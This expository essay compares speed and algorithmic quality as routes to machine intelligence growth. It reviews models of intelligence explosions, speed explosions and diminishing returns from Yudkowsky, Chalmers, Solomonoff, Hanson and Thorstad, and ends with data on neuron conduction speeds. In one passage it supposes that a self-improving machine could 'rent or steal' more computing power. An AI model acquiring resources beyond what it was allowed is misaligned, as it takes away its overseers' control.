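# Faster minds and smarter minds: what speed and better algorithms each add to the growth of intelligence

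## What are the ways in which a mind can be improved?

A mind, whether a brain or a computer program, can improve by thinking faster or by thinking better. The difference matters to theorists of artificial intelligence because many of them expect machines one day to design their own successors, and the growth of such machines would depend on which kind of improvement adds more. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) expected better methods of thought to add more than speed. He remarked that the dominant species on the planet did not evolve the fastest neurons, and wrote that "sped-up humans would not constitute superintelligences". A superintelligence is, roughly, a system far more capable than any human.

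Speed here is the number of steps of thought a mind completes per second while its way of thinking stays the same. Quality is how well the mind thinks per step, meaning what it can represent, notice, infer and choose. Quality depends largely on the mind's cognitive algorithms, the procedures a brain or program uses to turn information into conclusions and decisions.

### Four investments

Yudkowsky treats improving a mind as an investment of resources that returns problem-solving ability. The resources can go into faster minds, larger minds, more minds or better-designed minds. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), compares a mind to a baker, and the comparison can be extended to all four. A baker can work faster, buy a bigger oven, hire help, or learn to bake better bread. The first three mostly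 produce more of the same bread, although a bigger oven may also fit a loaf that was too big for the old one.

The clearest example of a faster mind is a whole brain emulation (a detailed software copy of a brain) running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post that reproduces a passage from Bostrom, says that an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

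A larger mind has more processing parts inside one well-connected whole. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between the two species to algorithms. He reasons that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up ape brain had been enough, *Homo sapiens* would probably have taken much less time to evolve.

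Adding more minds creates a communication problem. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team that more than fifty thousand people joined at some point, with about five thousand voting on a typical move. The team played far above the level of its best members, in Yudkowsky's judgement, but Kasparov still won after four months and sixty-two moves. Yudkowsky attributes this partly to how little people can convey in speech. Players could only describe their analysis in words, whereas a computer program might copy its whole state of mind to a hundred others. Yudkowsky added in a later note that Kasparov was reading the team's public discussion while he played, which makes the game weaker evidence.

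Running emulations faster and running more of them also compete for the same computing power. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* says that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power. *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of emulated people, likewise takes hardware cost to be roughly proportional to speed over a wide range. The computing power that runs one emulation at a thousand times human speed could therefore run about a thousand emulations at human speed, although the thousand would need far more memory because each has its own brain's contents to store.

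*Superintelligence 5* argues for a single fast mind over a group. A group helps only when a task can be divided, and it loses some effort to communication. The guide acknowledges that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but argues that a single fast system could also try varied approaches at different times. This assumes that the system can adopt approaches foreign to it, an ability that speed alone does not provide.

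### What counts as intelligence

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across many environments. Yudkowsky's working definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", means much the same. The chess computer Deep Blue could win at chess but do nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

Defining intelligence in terms of goals leaves open whether speed is part of it. Many goals have deadlines, and a player who finds the winning move after time runs out has lost the game, so a faster mind would often count as more intelligent. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumed that intelligence and speed are conceptually independent, so that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. This assumption makes it possible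 to compare the two, but does not establish which is worth more.

Chalmers makes an assumption here, but the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) gives an argument. He points out that pattern recognition needs a large memory with efficient and reliable retrieval, while raw speed "can always be ramped up with enough parallelism", and he finds it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence. Parallelism works for recognising a face, where many processors can compare many features at once, but it works less well for a long proof, where each step needs the result of the previous one and extra processors have to wait.

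Bostrom, by contrast, counts speed as one of three forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the first form as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, defines the second as a system made up of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "across many very general domains" vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines the third as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom explains this third form by analogy with the gap between other animals and humans. He had changed his view on the collective form, since the definition he used sixteen years earlier, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), excluded companies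 and the scientific community.

Each form of superintelligence suits different tasks, which Bostrom calls a difference in "direct reach". He thinks their "indirect reach" is the same, because any one form could eventually build the other two. If he is right, the choice between speed and quality mainly affects how soon a given ability arrives and how many resources it takes.

Two decades before Bostrom's book, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge divided superhuman minds into two grades in *Technological Singularity* (1993). "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that thinks much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind. Vinge admitted that he could not describe it precisely, but he thought the difference was profound, and he doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever reach a human insight. He complained that many speculations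 about superintelligence rest on the weak model.

Whether sped-up humans would be superintelligences thus depends partly on how the word is defined. Bostrom would count them if they were fast enough. Vinge would count them as weak superintelligences, and Chalmers's stipulated definition would exclude them at any speed. Yudkowsky's sentence comes from a passage about how much each kind of improvement helps, and that question remains whichever definition we use.

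### Returns and reinvestment

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

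This argument doesn't depend on speed, only on a machine that designs better than people do. Chalmers calls a run of ever-faster machines designing ever-faster processors a "speed explosion", and notes that it and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Good expected computer pulses to be perhaps a million times as frequent as the brain's, but he still thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of elements working at once, as in a brain. He wasn't certain, because a machine built from parts more reliable than neurons might need fewer operations.

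Good also thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This is a very optimistic guess about returns, the gain in problem-solving ability from a given added investment in a mind.

An intelligence explosion requires the improved mind to use its new abilities to improve itself or its successor again, which Yudkowsky calls cognitive reinvestment. High returns on a single investment are not enough. He illustrates reinvestment with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where the key quantity was *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. With *k* at 1.0006, the reactor's output doubled every two minutes.

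A simplified version of the arithmetic of a uranium chain reaction can also describe a mind that improves itself. If each unit of improvement enables the mind to make *k* more, one unit leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … units, including the first. If *k* is below one, the total is 1/(1 − *k*), which is two units when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is one or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky does not argue by analogy from uranium to minds. *k* also might not stay constant, because a mind could use up the easy improvements or get better at finding new ones.

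Yudkowsky also sets out the case for low returns. On many problems known to computer science, performance rises only linearly as computing power grows exponentially, so an amount of work *w* might yield an improvement of only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithm is base ten, the first round yields 3 units. Adding those to the work raises the yield to about 3.0013, and further rounds barely change it. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle". He cites human evolution as evidence against it, because evolution did not need exponentially more time or brain tissue for each large gain in ability. He adds that people have never been able to reinvest in the full sense. They invented farming, science and computers, but could not use those gains to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms.

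*Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's guide to Bostrom's next chapter, presents his formula for the same considerations. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the optimization power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so high recalcitrance means low returns. Reinvestment adds to optimization power. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the effort that improves it.

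The four investments also affect one another's returns. In Yudkowsky's business example, an innovation that costs $1 million and improves every process by 1 percent is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company and an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, better algorithms and more hardware each make the other more valuable to a mind. He sees this pattern in human ancestry. If better algorithms had only let a smaller brain do the same work, brains would have shrunk to save energy, but they grew. We therefore can't compare speed with quality without specifying what else the mind already has, because neither has a fixed rate of return.

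### Two senses of "better algorithm"

An algorithm can be better in two ways. One of them, reaching the same answers in fewer steps, resembles an increase in speed. A child can add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 with 999 additions. One who knows that the total is 1,000 × 1,001 ÷ 2 gets 500,500 with one multiplication and one division, and so appears to calculate about 500 times as fast. Yudkowsky expects early AI systems to take many more successive steps per thought than they need, so that better algorithms would greatly increase what he calls effective cognitive speed.

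A better algorithm can also reach answers that the old one could not reach in any feasible number of steps. A lock with a hundred dials, each with ten digits, has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. A thief who tries them all at a billion attempts per second would need up to 10⁹¹ seconds. A thief a million times faster would still need up to 10⁸⁵ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. But a thief who notices that each dial clicks softly at the right digit can open the lock in at most 1,000 attempts.

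Yudkowsky's example concerns what a mind can represent. He says some people probably cannot understand linear algebra. If such a person were immortal and never bored, they could still simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by working through every step of the computation by hand on an endless paper tape. The simulation would produce correct linear algebra, but the person would still not understand it.

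The same example supports the objection that if a slow, patient person can reach any computable answer this way, quality might be only a very large difference in speed. This is correct in principle if the number of steps does not matter. Yudkowsky replies that an immortal mouse would pass the same test and still accomplish less than a human over any period worth considering. The word "feasible" is therefore needed to separate the two senses.

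The gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the problem. A child adding the numbers from 1 to a trillion, one per second, would need about 32,000 years, while the formula for such sums still takes two operations. A brain that ran 500 times faster would gain that same factor on every task. The formula gains a factor of 500 on the sum from 1 to 1,000 and 500 billion on the sum from 1 to a trillion, but it doesn't help with a list of numbers that follows no pattern.

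## How does growth by faster computers differ from growth by better algorithms?

If machines did the research that improves machines, faster computers and better algorithms would each help produce the next improvement. The effect of speed is easier to measure, because a machine running twice as fast does two years of thinking in one calendar year. A better algorithm can also change what the machines can discover, and that effect has no agreed measure.

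### The speed explosion

For decades, chip makers doubled the computing power of their products at regular intervals. The best-known form of this pattern is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if computer programs as capable as people did the research. The programs would need two years of their own thinking time each time they doubled the speed of computers. After the first doubling, they would run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one calendar year and the one after that six months. The intervals in years are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their sum never exceeds four years.

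The total time follows the same formula as a chain reaction with *k* below one. If the first interval lasts *a* years and each later interval is *r* times as long as the one before, the total is *a*/(1 − *r*). Here *a* is 2 and *r* is ½, so the total is 2/(1 − ½) = 4 years. Because this series adds up time rather than improvements, a finite total means that an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years, whereas in the chain reaction it meant that growth stopped.

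The researchers could also use each small gain in speed as it arrives instead of waiting for a full doubling. Their speed *s* would then grow according to d*s*/d*t* = *as*², where *a* is (ln 2)/2 per year. One factor of *s* appears because computers improve by a fixed percentage for each year of thought, and the other because a calendar year contains *s* years of thought. The solution, *s* = 1/(1 − *at*), becomes infinite after about 2.9 years. Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date is called hyperbolic. Yudkowsky gives an equivalent equation in his 2013 report but doesn't treat the infinity as a forecast.

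The laws of physics rule out infinite speed, as Chalmers points out, but the limit may be far above the brain's speed. Yudkowsky argues that thinking a million times faster than a human is physically possible. Twenty doublings would reach that speed, and in the simple series the twentieth would finish two minutes before the four years were up. But engineers would have to design and build the twentieth generation of computers in two minutes, so the series must break down much earlier unless manufacturing also speeds up.

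Chalmers traces the argument to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but in Solomonoff's model each machine researcher always thinks at the same speed, and as computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more of them. Let *N* be the size of the research community, *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the yearly spending on machine researchers. Both *N* and *x* start at 1. Solomonoff's equations are d*N*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *AN*. The first says that the community grows at the rate at which the spending buys machine researchers, and the second that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. He set *A* at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years.

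*N* becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive *R*. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, and Solomonoff calculated that *N* becomes infinite after 4.62 years. The wait is 11.11 years if *R* is 0.1 and 21.51 years if *R* is 0.01, so a budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff warned that such an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid, but he still thought that growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely within the 11 years.

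In his equations, twice as many researchers produce as much as the same number thinking twice as fast. This holds only if the work can be divided perfectly among them. Yudkowsky doubts that it can, and cites a saying among software developers that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He also points out that the chip maker Intel has not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, which suggests that many of its discoveries have to be made one after another.

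Computers already help engineers design chips, but this feedback loop is much weaker than the one in the speed explosion. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an online essay, describes a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers have to work with computers from 1998. The author thinks progress would not fall back to anything like its 1998 level. A likely reason is that the pace depends in large part on the engineers' own thinking, which new chips don't speed up. The speed explosion requires researchers who run on the chips themselves, so that faster chips make them think faster.

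### When each doubling is harder than the last

The simple series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Researchers with that much computing power ought to improve chips faster than people do. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the work might get harder at the same rate as the researchers got better at it.

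We can test this suggestion by assuming that each doubling takes *c* times as much work as the last. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so each interval is *c*/2 times as long as the one before. If we number the intervals from zero, interval *n* lasts 2(*c*/2)ⁿ years. When *c* is below 2, the intervals add up to 4/(2 − *c*) years.

| Work for each doubling, relative to the last (*c*) | First four intervals (years) | Time for ten doublings | Time for unlimited doublings |
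|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | just under 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | about 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | never complete |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | about 227 years | never complete |

In Kurzweil's suggestion, *c* is exactly 2, and speed doubles every two years for as long as the pattern lasts. If *c* is 3, growth keeps slowing but never stops. The dividing line is 2 because each step doubles the researchers' speed. If each improvement made research only 10 percent faster, growth would accelerate only while each improvement took less than 10 percent more work than the last.

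Yudkowsky thinks it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just as machines took over the research. A steady rise in difficulty would need no coincidence, and there is some evidence of how fast it has been. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), by the philosopher David Thorstad, cites an economic study which found that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. At one doubling every two years, that is about 21.5 doublings, so each took about 14 percent more effort than the last. With a *c* of 1.14, the simple series takes about 4.7 years instead of 4.

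This estimate is rough because it treats all research effort as thinking, when much of it goes into equipment, and uses the number of transistors on a chip as a stand-in for the speed of a single line of thought. Still, it suggests that the past rise in difficulty alone would have been far too slow to prevent a speed explosion.

### Faster and smarter at once

Chalmers combines the two kinds of growth in one example, in which a machine can build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent within two years of its own thinking time, and every successor can do the same. An unlimited number of generations again fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence grow past any finite level.

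After twenty generations, speed has increased about a millionfold and intelligence only 6.7 times. Suppose speed then reaches a physical limit. Two years of thought now take about a minute, so if the 10 percent gains continued, intelligence would double roughly every seven minutes. Had speed never increased, the same gains would take more than fourteen years to double it. In this example, speed determines how soon improvements in intelligence arrive, but intelligence can keep growing after speed stops increasing. The example depends heavily on the assumptions that another 10 percent always takes two years of thought and that intelligence can be measured on a scale where "10 percent more intelligent" has a clear meaning.

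Chalmers points out that either kind of growth could happen without the other. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a world that consists only of games of noughts and crosses. Players could easily learn the perfect strategy, and after that they could keep getting faster but could not play any better. Hutter also notes that if a simulated society and its surroundings sped up by the same factor, the inhabitants would notice no change except that the outside world seemed to slow down. Conversely, a machine could keep finding better ways to think on a computer whose speed never changed.

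### Generations and delays

Yudkowsky's multiplication factor *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. It leaves out how long they take, and his example of the Chicago reactor shows how much this matters. The reactor's *k* was 1.0006, but this included the about 0.6 percent of neutrons that were released late, as short-lived fission products broke down. For the "prompt" neutrons, which are released immediately, *k* was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons allowed. If *k* had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

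He describes three possible futures for machines that improve themselves. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below one. Engineers might build a machine as clever as John von Neumann, but it would achieve less than von Neumann did because people have already made the easy discoveries. Faster chips would accomplish so little that Intel would have no reason to build new factories.

If *k* is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy already behaves like this. People reinvest their discoveries, and output grows roughly exponentially. Machines would at first do a small share of the world's mental work, and growth would speed up gradually as they became cheaper and did more of it.

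An "intelligence explosion" requires a prompt *k* well above one, meaning the machine's improvements must multiply without long waits between them. A program can use the gain almost immediately when it rewrites its own code or rents more computers, but if it needs a faster chip, it has to wait for a factory. Yudkowsky's scenario begins with the quick improvements. He supposes that by the time they run out, the machine is clever enough to design manufacturing tools that make physical improvements quick as well.

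### Why Yudkowsky came to favour algorithms

Yudkowsky, who later ranked algorithms above speed, wrote on a mailing list in 1996 that "all you need is recursive Moore's Law" to outrun any task, with no increase in smartness. Robin Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that "Computer power does not equal smartness" and asked for a more detailed argument.

Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, called the speed explosion an illustration of positive feedback rather than a plausible situation, because the doublings might not continue and machines might not have the same abilities as people. The scenario also left out increases in intelligence, so he regarded it as the least one should expect. By 2013 he no longer thought faster hardware would be a key continuing factor.

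One difference is how long it takes to reinvest a gain. A machine can change its code and benefit within hours, whereas a new generation of chips takes years. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 1.001 times its value in an hour with one that returns 100 times its value in a year. If the machine reinvests the hourly gain for a year, or 8,760 hours, it multiplies the original investment by 1.001⁸⁷⁶⁰, which is about 6,300. It passes a hundredfold return after 192 days.

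A second reason is that single chips had almost stopped getting faster. Until about 2004, each generation of processors carried out successive steps more quickly than the last. After that, as Yudkowsky noted in 2013, new factories kept putting more transistors on each chip but hardly sped up those steps. Extra transistors can run more researchers, as in Solomonoff's model, but they don't make any one of them think faster. This weakens the idea of a speed explosion driven by new chips, although a machine might still think faster by using a method with fewer steps.

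Yudkowsky also thinks that human methods of thought could be much better. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although the brain has about 10¹⁴ processing elements. We play chess with a visual system that evolved to spot predators. He admits that no single study shows the human mind to be badly designed, and says his view is an impression from long acquaintance with psychology. Poor mental arithmetic shows that the brain uses its resources inefficiently on some tasks. It is weaker evidence about scientific research, where a better method might be hard to find even if one exists.

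He also argues from human evolution that if blind selection could keep improving minds at a steady pace, researchers who become better at research with every step should be able to go much further. A mind would then either get stuck at a low level or accelerate quickly once it could make improvements that mattered, and he expects few machines to spend long in between.

Yudkowsky suspects, though he says he is uncertain, that a machine that starts out slow and needs a large share of the world's computers just to run could leave its builders less time to react, even though they might expect more. Such a machine would have poor algorithms and a huge amount of hardware, so it would gain more from each improvement in its algorithms, because the improvement would apply to all of that hardware at once.

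### Do the small gains keep coming?

The figure of 6,300 depends heavily on the machine improving by another tenth of a percent every hour for a year. If each gain is 0.02 percent smaller than the one before, the year's growth falls to about 62-fold, and the hundredfold investment does better. If each gain is 0.1 percent smaller than the one before, the machine still improves every hour but never becomes more than about 2.7 times as good as it was at the start.

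Yudkowsky accepts that changes to code will eventually reach a ceiling, but he claims that a machine has a strong incentive to go as far as it can with code before it waits for new hardware. The comparison supports this claim about the order of investments, but it gives no reason to think that the ceiling is high. He bases his case for a high ceiling on the inefficiency of human thought and on evolution.

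He also uses an example to show how one part of a mind can hold back the rest. Every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of effort, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals therefore take 54 units, of which the buns account for 9. If the buns took no effort, the hot dogs for ten meals would still take 55 units, so 54 units would still make only nine meals. Similarly, a large improvement in one of a machine's algorithms might achieve little if another algorithm is the limiting one.

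Hutter is more doubtful about what algorithms can do alone. He imagines a society of intelligent programs running on a fixed amount of computing power. They could copy themselves, breed better programs and invent new technologies inside their world, but he finds an intelligence explosion there implausible "even with algorithmic improvements". This is more a judgement than a proof, but his discussion of chess shows how it could be true. A program could play chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, but no computer in our universe could run that search. With fixed computing power, a chess program can get only as close to perfect play as its computer allows.

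Yudkowsky's machine can rent or steal more computing power while it improves its code. Hutter agrees that extra computing power helps only if the algorithm uses it well, and notes that many learning programs stop improving however much they get. So the two mainly disagree about how much better existing computers could think with better programs. Neither measures this, and AI research provides more direct evidence than either argument.

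### Hanson's economy of many minds

Hanson expects rapid growth too, but from a larger number of workers. Once brain emulations exist, anyone who can afford a computer can have another skilled worker almost immediately. Investment in computers then adds to the labour force, so the economy can grow much faster than it does now. On this view, no single machine needs to improve itself dramatically.

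Hanson bases his forecast on past changes in the growth of the world economy. By his figures, as Hutter quotes them, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and about every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. In a 2008 blog post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson predicted that the next change would bring a doubling time of between a week and a month. He prefers this kind of estimate, which psychologists call the "outside view", because people who reason from the details of a plan tend to be overconfident. In experiments, people who recall when they finished their Christmas shopping last year predict this year's finish more accurately than people who imagine each step.

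He also distrusts new concepts that nobody has tested on familiar cases. We can count transistors and measure economic output, but we have no such record of the returns on improving a mind's algorithms. Yudkowsky attributes to him, without having confirmed it, the view that progress in computer science comes from very many contributors, each adding a tiny fraction, and that one more contributor, even a machine, would not change that.

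Yudkowsky replies with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics that a pattern can fail when its causes change. In the 1970s, economists found that a known relationship between unemployment and inflation changed once the American central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers adjusted their expectations. The growth rates in Hanson's record all come from people with the same kind of brain, so Yudkowsky doubts that those rates apply to workers who can change their own speed, size and algorithms.

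He also complains that people who take the outside view choose different comparisons. Kurzweil compares the arrival of superhuman machines with Moore's law, Hanson with farming and industry, and another writer with prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. These comparisons give incompatible forecasts, and the method gives us no way to choose among them.

Yudkowsky ranks investment in better-designed minds highest, followed by faster or larger minds, and then more minds. He puts speed above numbers because one fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, while several slow ones can't always do the work of a fast one. He puts design first because, he argues, no number of chimpanzees could match a person's intellectual output. In response to a draft of the report, Hanson said that he had left speed and design out of his model to keep it manageable,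 and did not think their effects negligible.

The chimpanzee example is good evidence that numbers cannot always replace quality, but it doesn't show that machines near the human level would soon find improvements of comparable size. Yudkowsky concedes that his model gives only vague predictions about the direction of the effect. Hanson's estimate is more precise, but it depends on the next change in growth resembling the earlier ones.

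### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach human intelligence, but denies that they would then improve at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. Even fast exponential growth might be too slow for what most writers call an explosion. Intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even doubling every two years, it would take twenty years. Most writers therefore assume hyperbolic growth. Thorstad notes that a well-known hyperbolic model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but population growth slowed instead. He argues that hyperbolic growth is such an unusual prediction that it needs unusually strong evidence.

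Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Machines may be better at remembering what others have found, but they would face the same difficulty. He adds that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement.

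Difficulty multiplies over many rounds, but so does a machine's speed. In the earlier calculation, each doubling of chip performance took about 14 percent more work than the last, which would be a serious burden for human researchers but a small one for researchers who became twice as fast each time. The drug figures imply a similar rise of roughly 16 percent every two years. Rising difficulty stops an intelligence explosion only if it grows faster than the researchers' ability, so we need to know both rates. A moderate rise in difficulty could therefore be enough to stop growth by algorithms if each new algorithm makes the researchers only slightly better.

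Bottlenecks are a greater threat to the speed explosion. Thorstad points out that if a tenth of the time a process takes can't be shortened, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Suppose that three months of each two-year doubling go into manufacturing, and that faster thought doesn't shorten them. The intervals become 2, 1.13, 0.69 and 0.47 years, and approach three months without falling below it, so an infinite series of doublings no longer fits into a finite time. Speed would still eventually double almost four times a year, or grow almost sixteenfold annually, until it met a physical limit. Changing a program's code requires no manufacturing, though the programmers may have to wait for experiments to find out whether the change works.

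Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's evidence for rapid growth. Chalmers assumes that a more intelligent machine will be better at designing machines by at least the same proportion. In support, he mentions that Alan Turing's abilities were not enormously greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of the kind. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right, and they leave Chalmers's assumption possible but poorly supported.

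Thorstad similarly criticizes Bostrom, who gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that machines have doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant human effort. The effort behind Moore's law actually rose eighteenfold. This correction alone slows Bostrom's growth but doesn't make it exponential, for the same reason that a *c* of 1.14 doesn't stop the speed series. Thorstad's stronger objection is that doubling a computer's capacity doesn't double its intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

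He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. A blog post from CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, notes that the Elo ratings of the best chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while both their computers and their algorithms improved exponentially. This is evidence that better algorithms, like faster hardware, bring diminishing returns, at least where the new algorithm mainly saves steps.

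The strength of this evidence depends on the scale. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64 percent, or odds of roughly 1.8 to 1. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same amount, so an advantage of 1,000 points means odds of more than 300 to 1. A straight line in Elo points is therefore an exponential curve in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Hutter warns that rescaling can also make bounded skill look unbounded. If a program's skill approaches a maximum of 1, relabeling each skill level *I* as 1/(1 − *I*) makes the number go to infinity, although the program plays no differently.

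For reinvestment, the useful scale would measure how much sooner a machine can produce its next improvement, which neither Elo points nor transistor counts do. Speed gains can be measured without choosing a scale of intelligence, because a machine that runs twice as fast finishes the same thinking in half the time.

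## Do the smartest brains have the fastest neurons?

Yudkowsky remarks that the dominant species did not evolve the fastest neurons. Humans are smarter than animals with faster neurons, which we would not expect if speed were the main source of intelligence. Something else must account for most of the human advantage, and he thinks it is mainly better cognitive algorithms.

Biologists can check the claim about neurons directly. The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that are harder to check: that evolution could have produced much faster brains if they had been worth having, and that humans dominate the planet because they think well individually rather than because they share what they know.

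### Which animals have the fastest nerves?

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, that travel along a thin fibre called the axon. Hartline and Colman (2007), in *Rapid Conduction and the Evolution of Giant Axons and Myelinated Fibers*, describe two ways animals have evolved faster axons. The first is a thicker axon, which resists current less. In a bare axon, speed rises with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes a fibre four times as wide. The second is myelin, an insulating wrap of fatty membranes with small gaps in it. The spike jumps from gap to gap, and its speed rises in direct proportion to the fibre's diameter over a wide range.

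Some shrimp use both methods and have the fastest known axons of any animal. BioNumbers' *Impulse conduction velocity, fastest known in the invertebrate (and vertebrate) system* gives a range of speeds for the Kuruma shrimp, with the upper end about twice the speed of the fastest vertebrate axons. Squid have the largest nervous system among invertebrates, but *Penaeid shrimp genome provides insights into benthic adaptation and frequent molting* puts their conduction speed at only a tenth of the shrimp's. *Saltatory axonal conduction in the avian retina* compares axons at the back of the eye, where all four bird species had faster axons than mice or guinea pigs. Axons there are much slower than the fastest nerves in the body.

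| Nerve fibre | Speed (metres per second) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kuruma shrimp, giant fibre | 90 to 210 | BioNumbers |
| Fastest vertebrate axons | about 100 | Hartline and Colman |
| Squid | 20 | *Penaeid shrimp genome* |
| Pigeon, retina | 2.07 | *Saltatory axonal conduction* |
| Zebra finch, retina | 1.55 | *Saltatory axonal conduction* |
| European quail, retina | 1.29 | *Saltatory axonal conduction* |
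| Bankiva chicken, retina | 1.08 | *Saltatory axonal conduction* |
| Guinea pig, retina | 0.86 | *Saltatory axonal conduction* |
| Mouse, retina | 0.65 | *Saltatory axonal conduction* |

The retinal figures are averages from tissue below body temperature, so those six species can be compared with each other but not with the rest of the table.

Yudkowsky's premise is therefore true of conduction speed. Invertebrates fit his argument especially well. Octopuses, cuttlefish and squid have some of the largest invertebrate brains, yet *Paradoxes in the Ontological Classification of Glia* notes that they lack the compact myelin that speeds conduction in vertebrates.

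Axon speed seems to be related more to an animal's way of life than to its intelligence. The shrimp's giant fibres run the length of its nerve cord and trigger a flap of the abdomen that carries it away from danger. Starting this escape a few thousandths of a second earlier may save the shrimp's life, but the fibres don't help it solve problems. Thick axons also drive the escape reactions of squid, crayfish, insects and fish. Pigeons and finches have faster retinal axons than quail and chickens, which live mostly on the ground.

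The shrimp's record also depends on the thickness of its axons. *Fenestration nodes and the wide submyelinic space*, a review of shrimp nerves, points out that a mammal's axon would carry signals at about 600 metres per second if it were 100 micrometres (a tenth of a millimetre) wide. The sodium current that produces a spike does rise faster in the shrimp, where it can peak in 100 microseconds, compared with about 150 in a frog and 180 in a rabbit. But these were all measured at around 20°C, far below a rabbit's body temperature.

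### Conduction and the speed of thought

Conduction speed only partly determines how many steps of thought a brain completes per second. Yudkowsky cites the "hundred-step rule" from neuroscience. Human neurons fire around a hundred times per second, so anything a person does in about a second can involve at most a hundred consecutive steps, although billions of neurons may work at each step. By this rule, a step takes about 10 milliseconds. A pulse takes one millisecond to travel 10 centimetres at 100 metres per second. In an axon as fast as a shrimp's, it would arrive half a millisecond sooner, shortening the step by about 5 percent.

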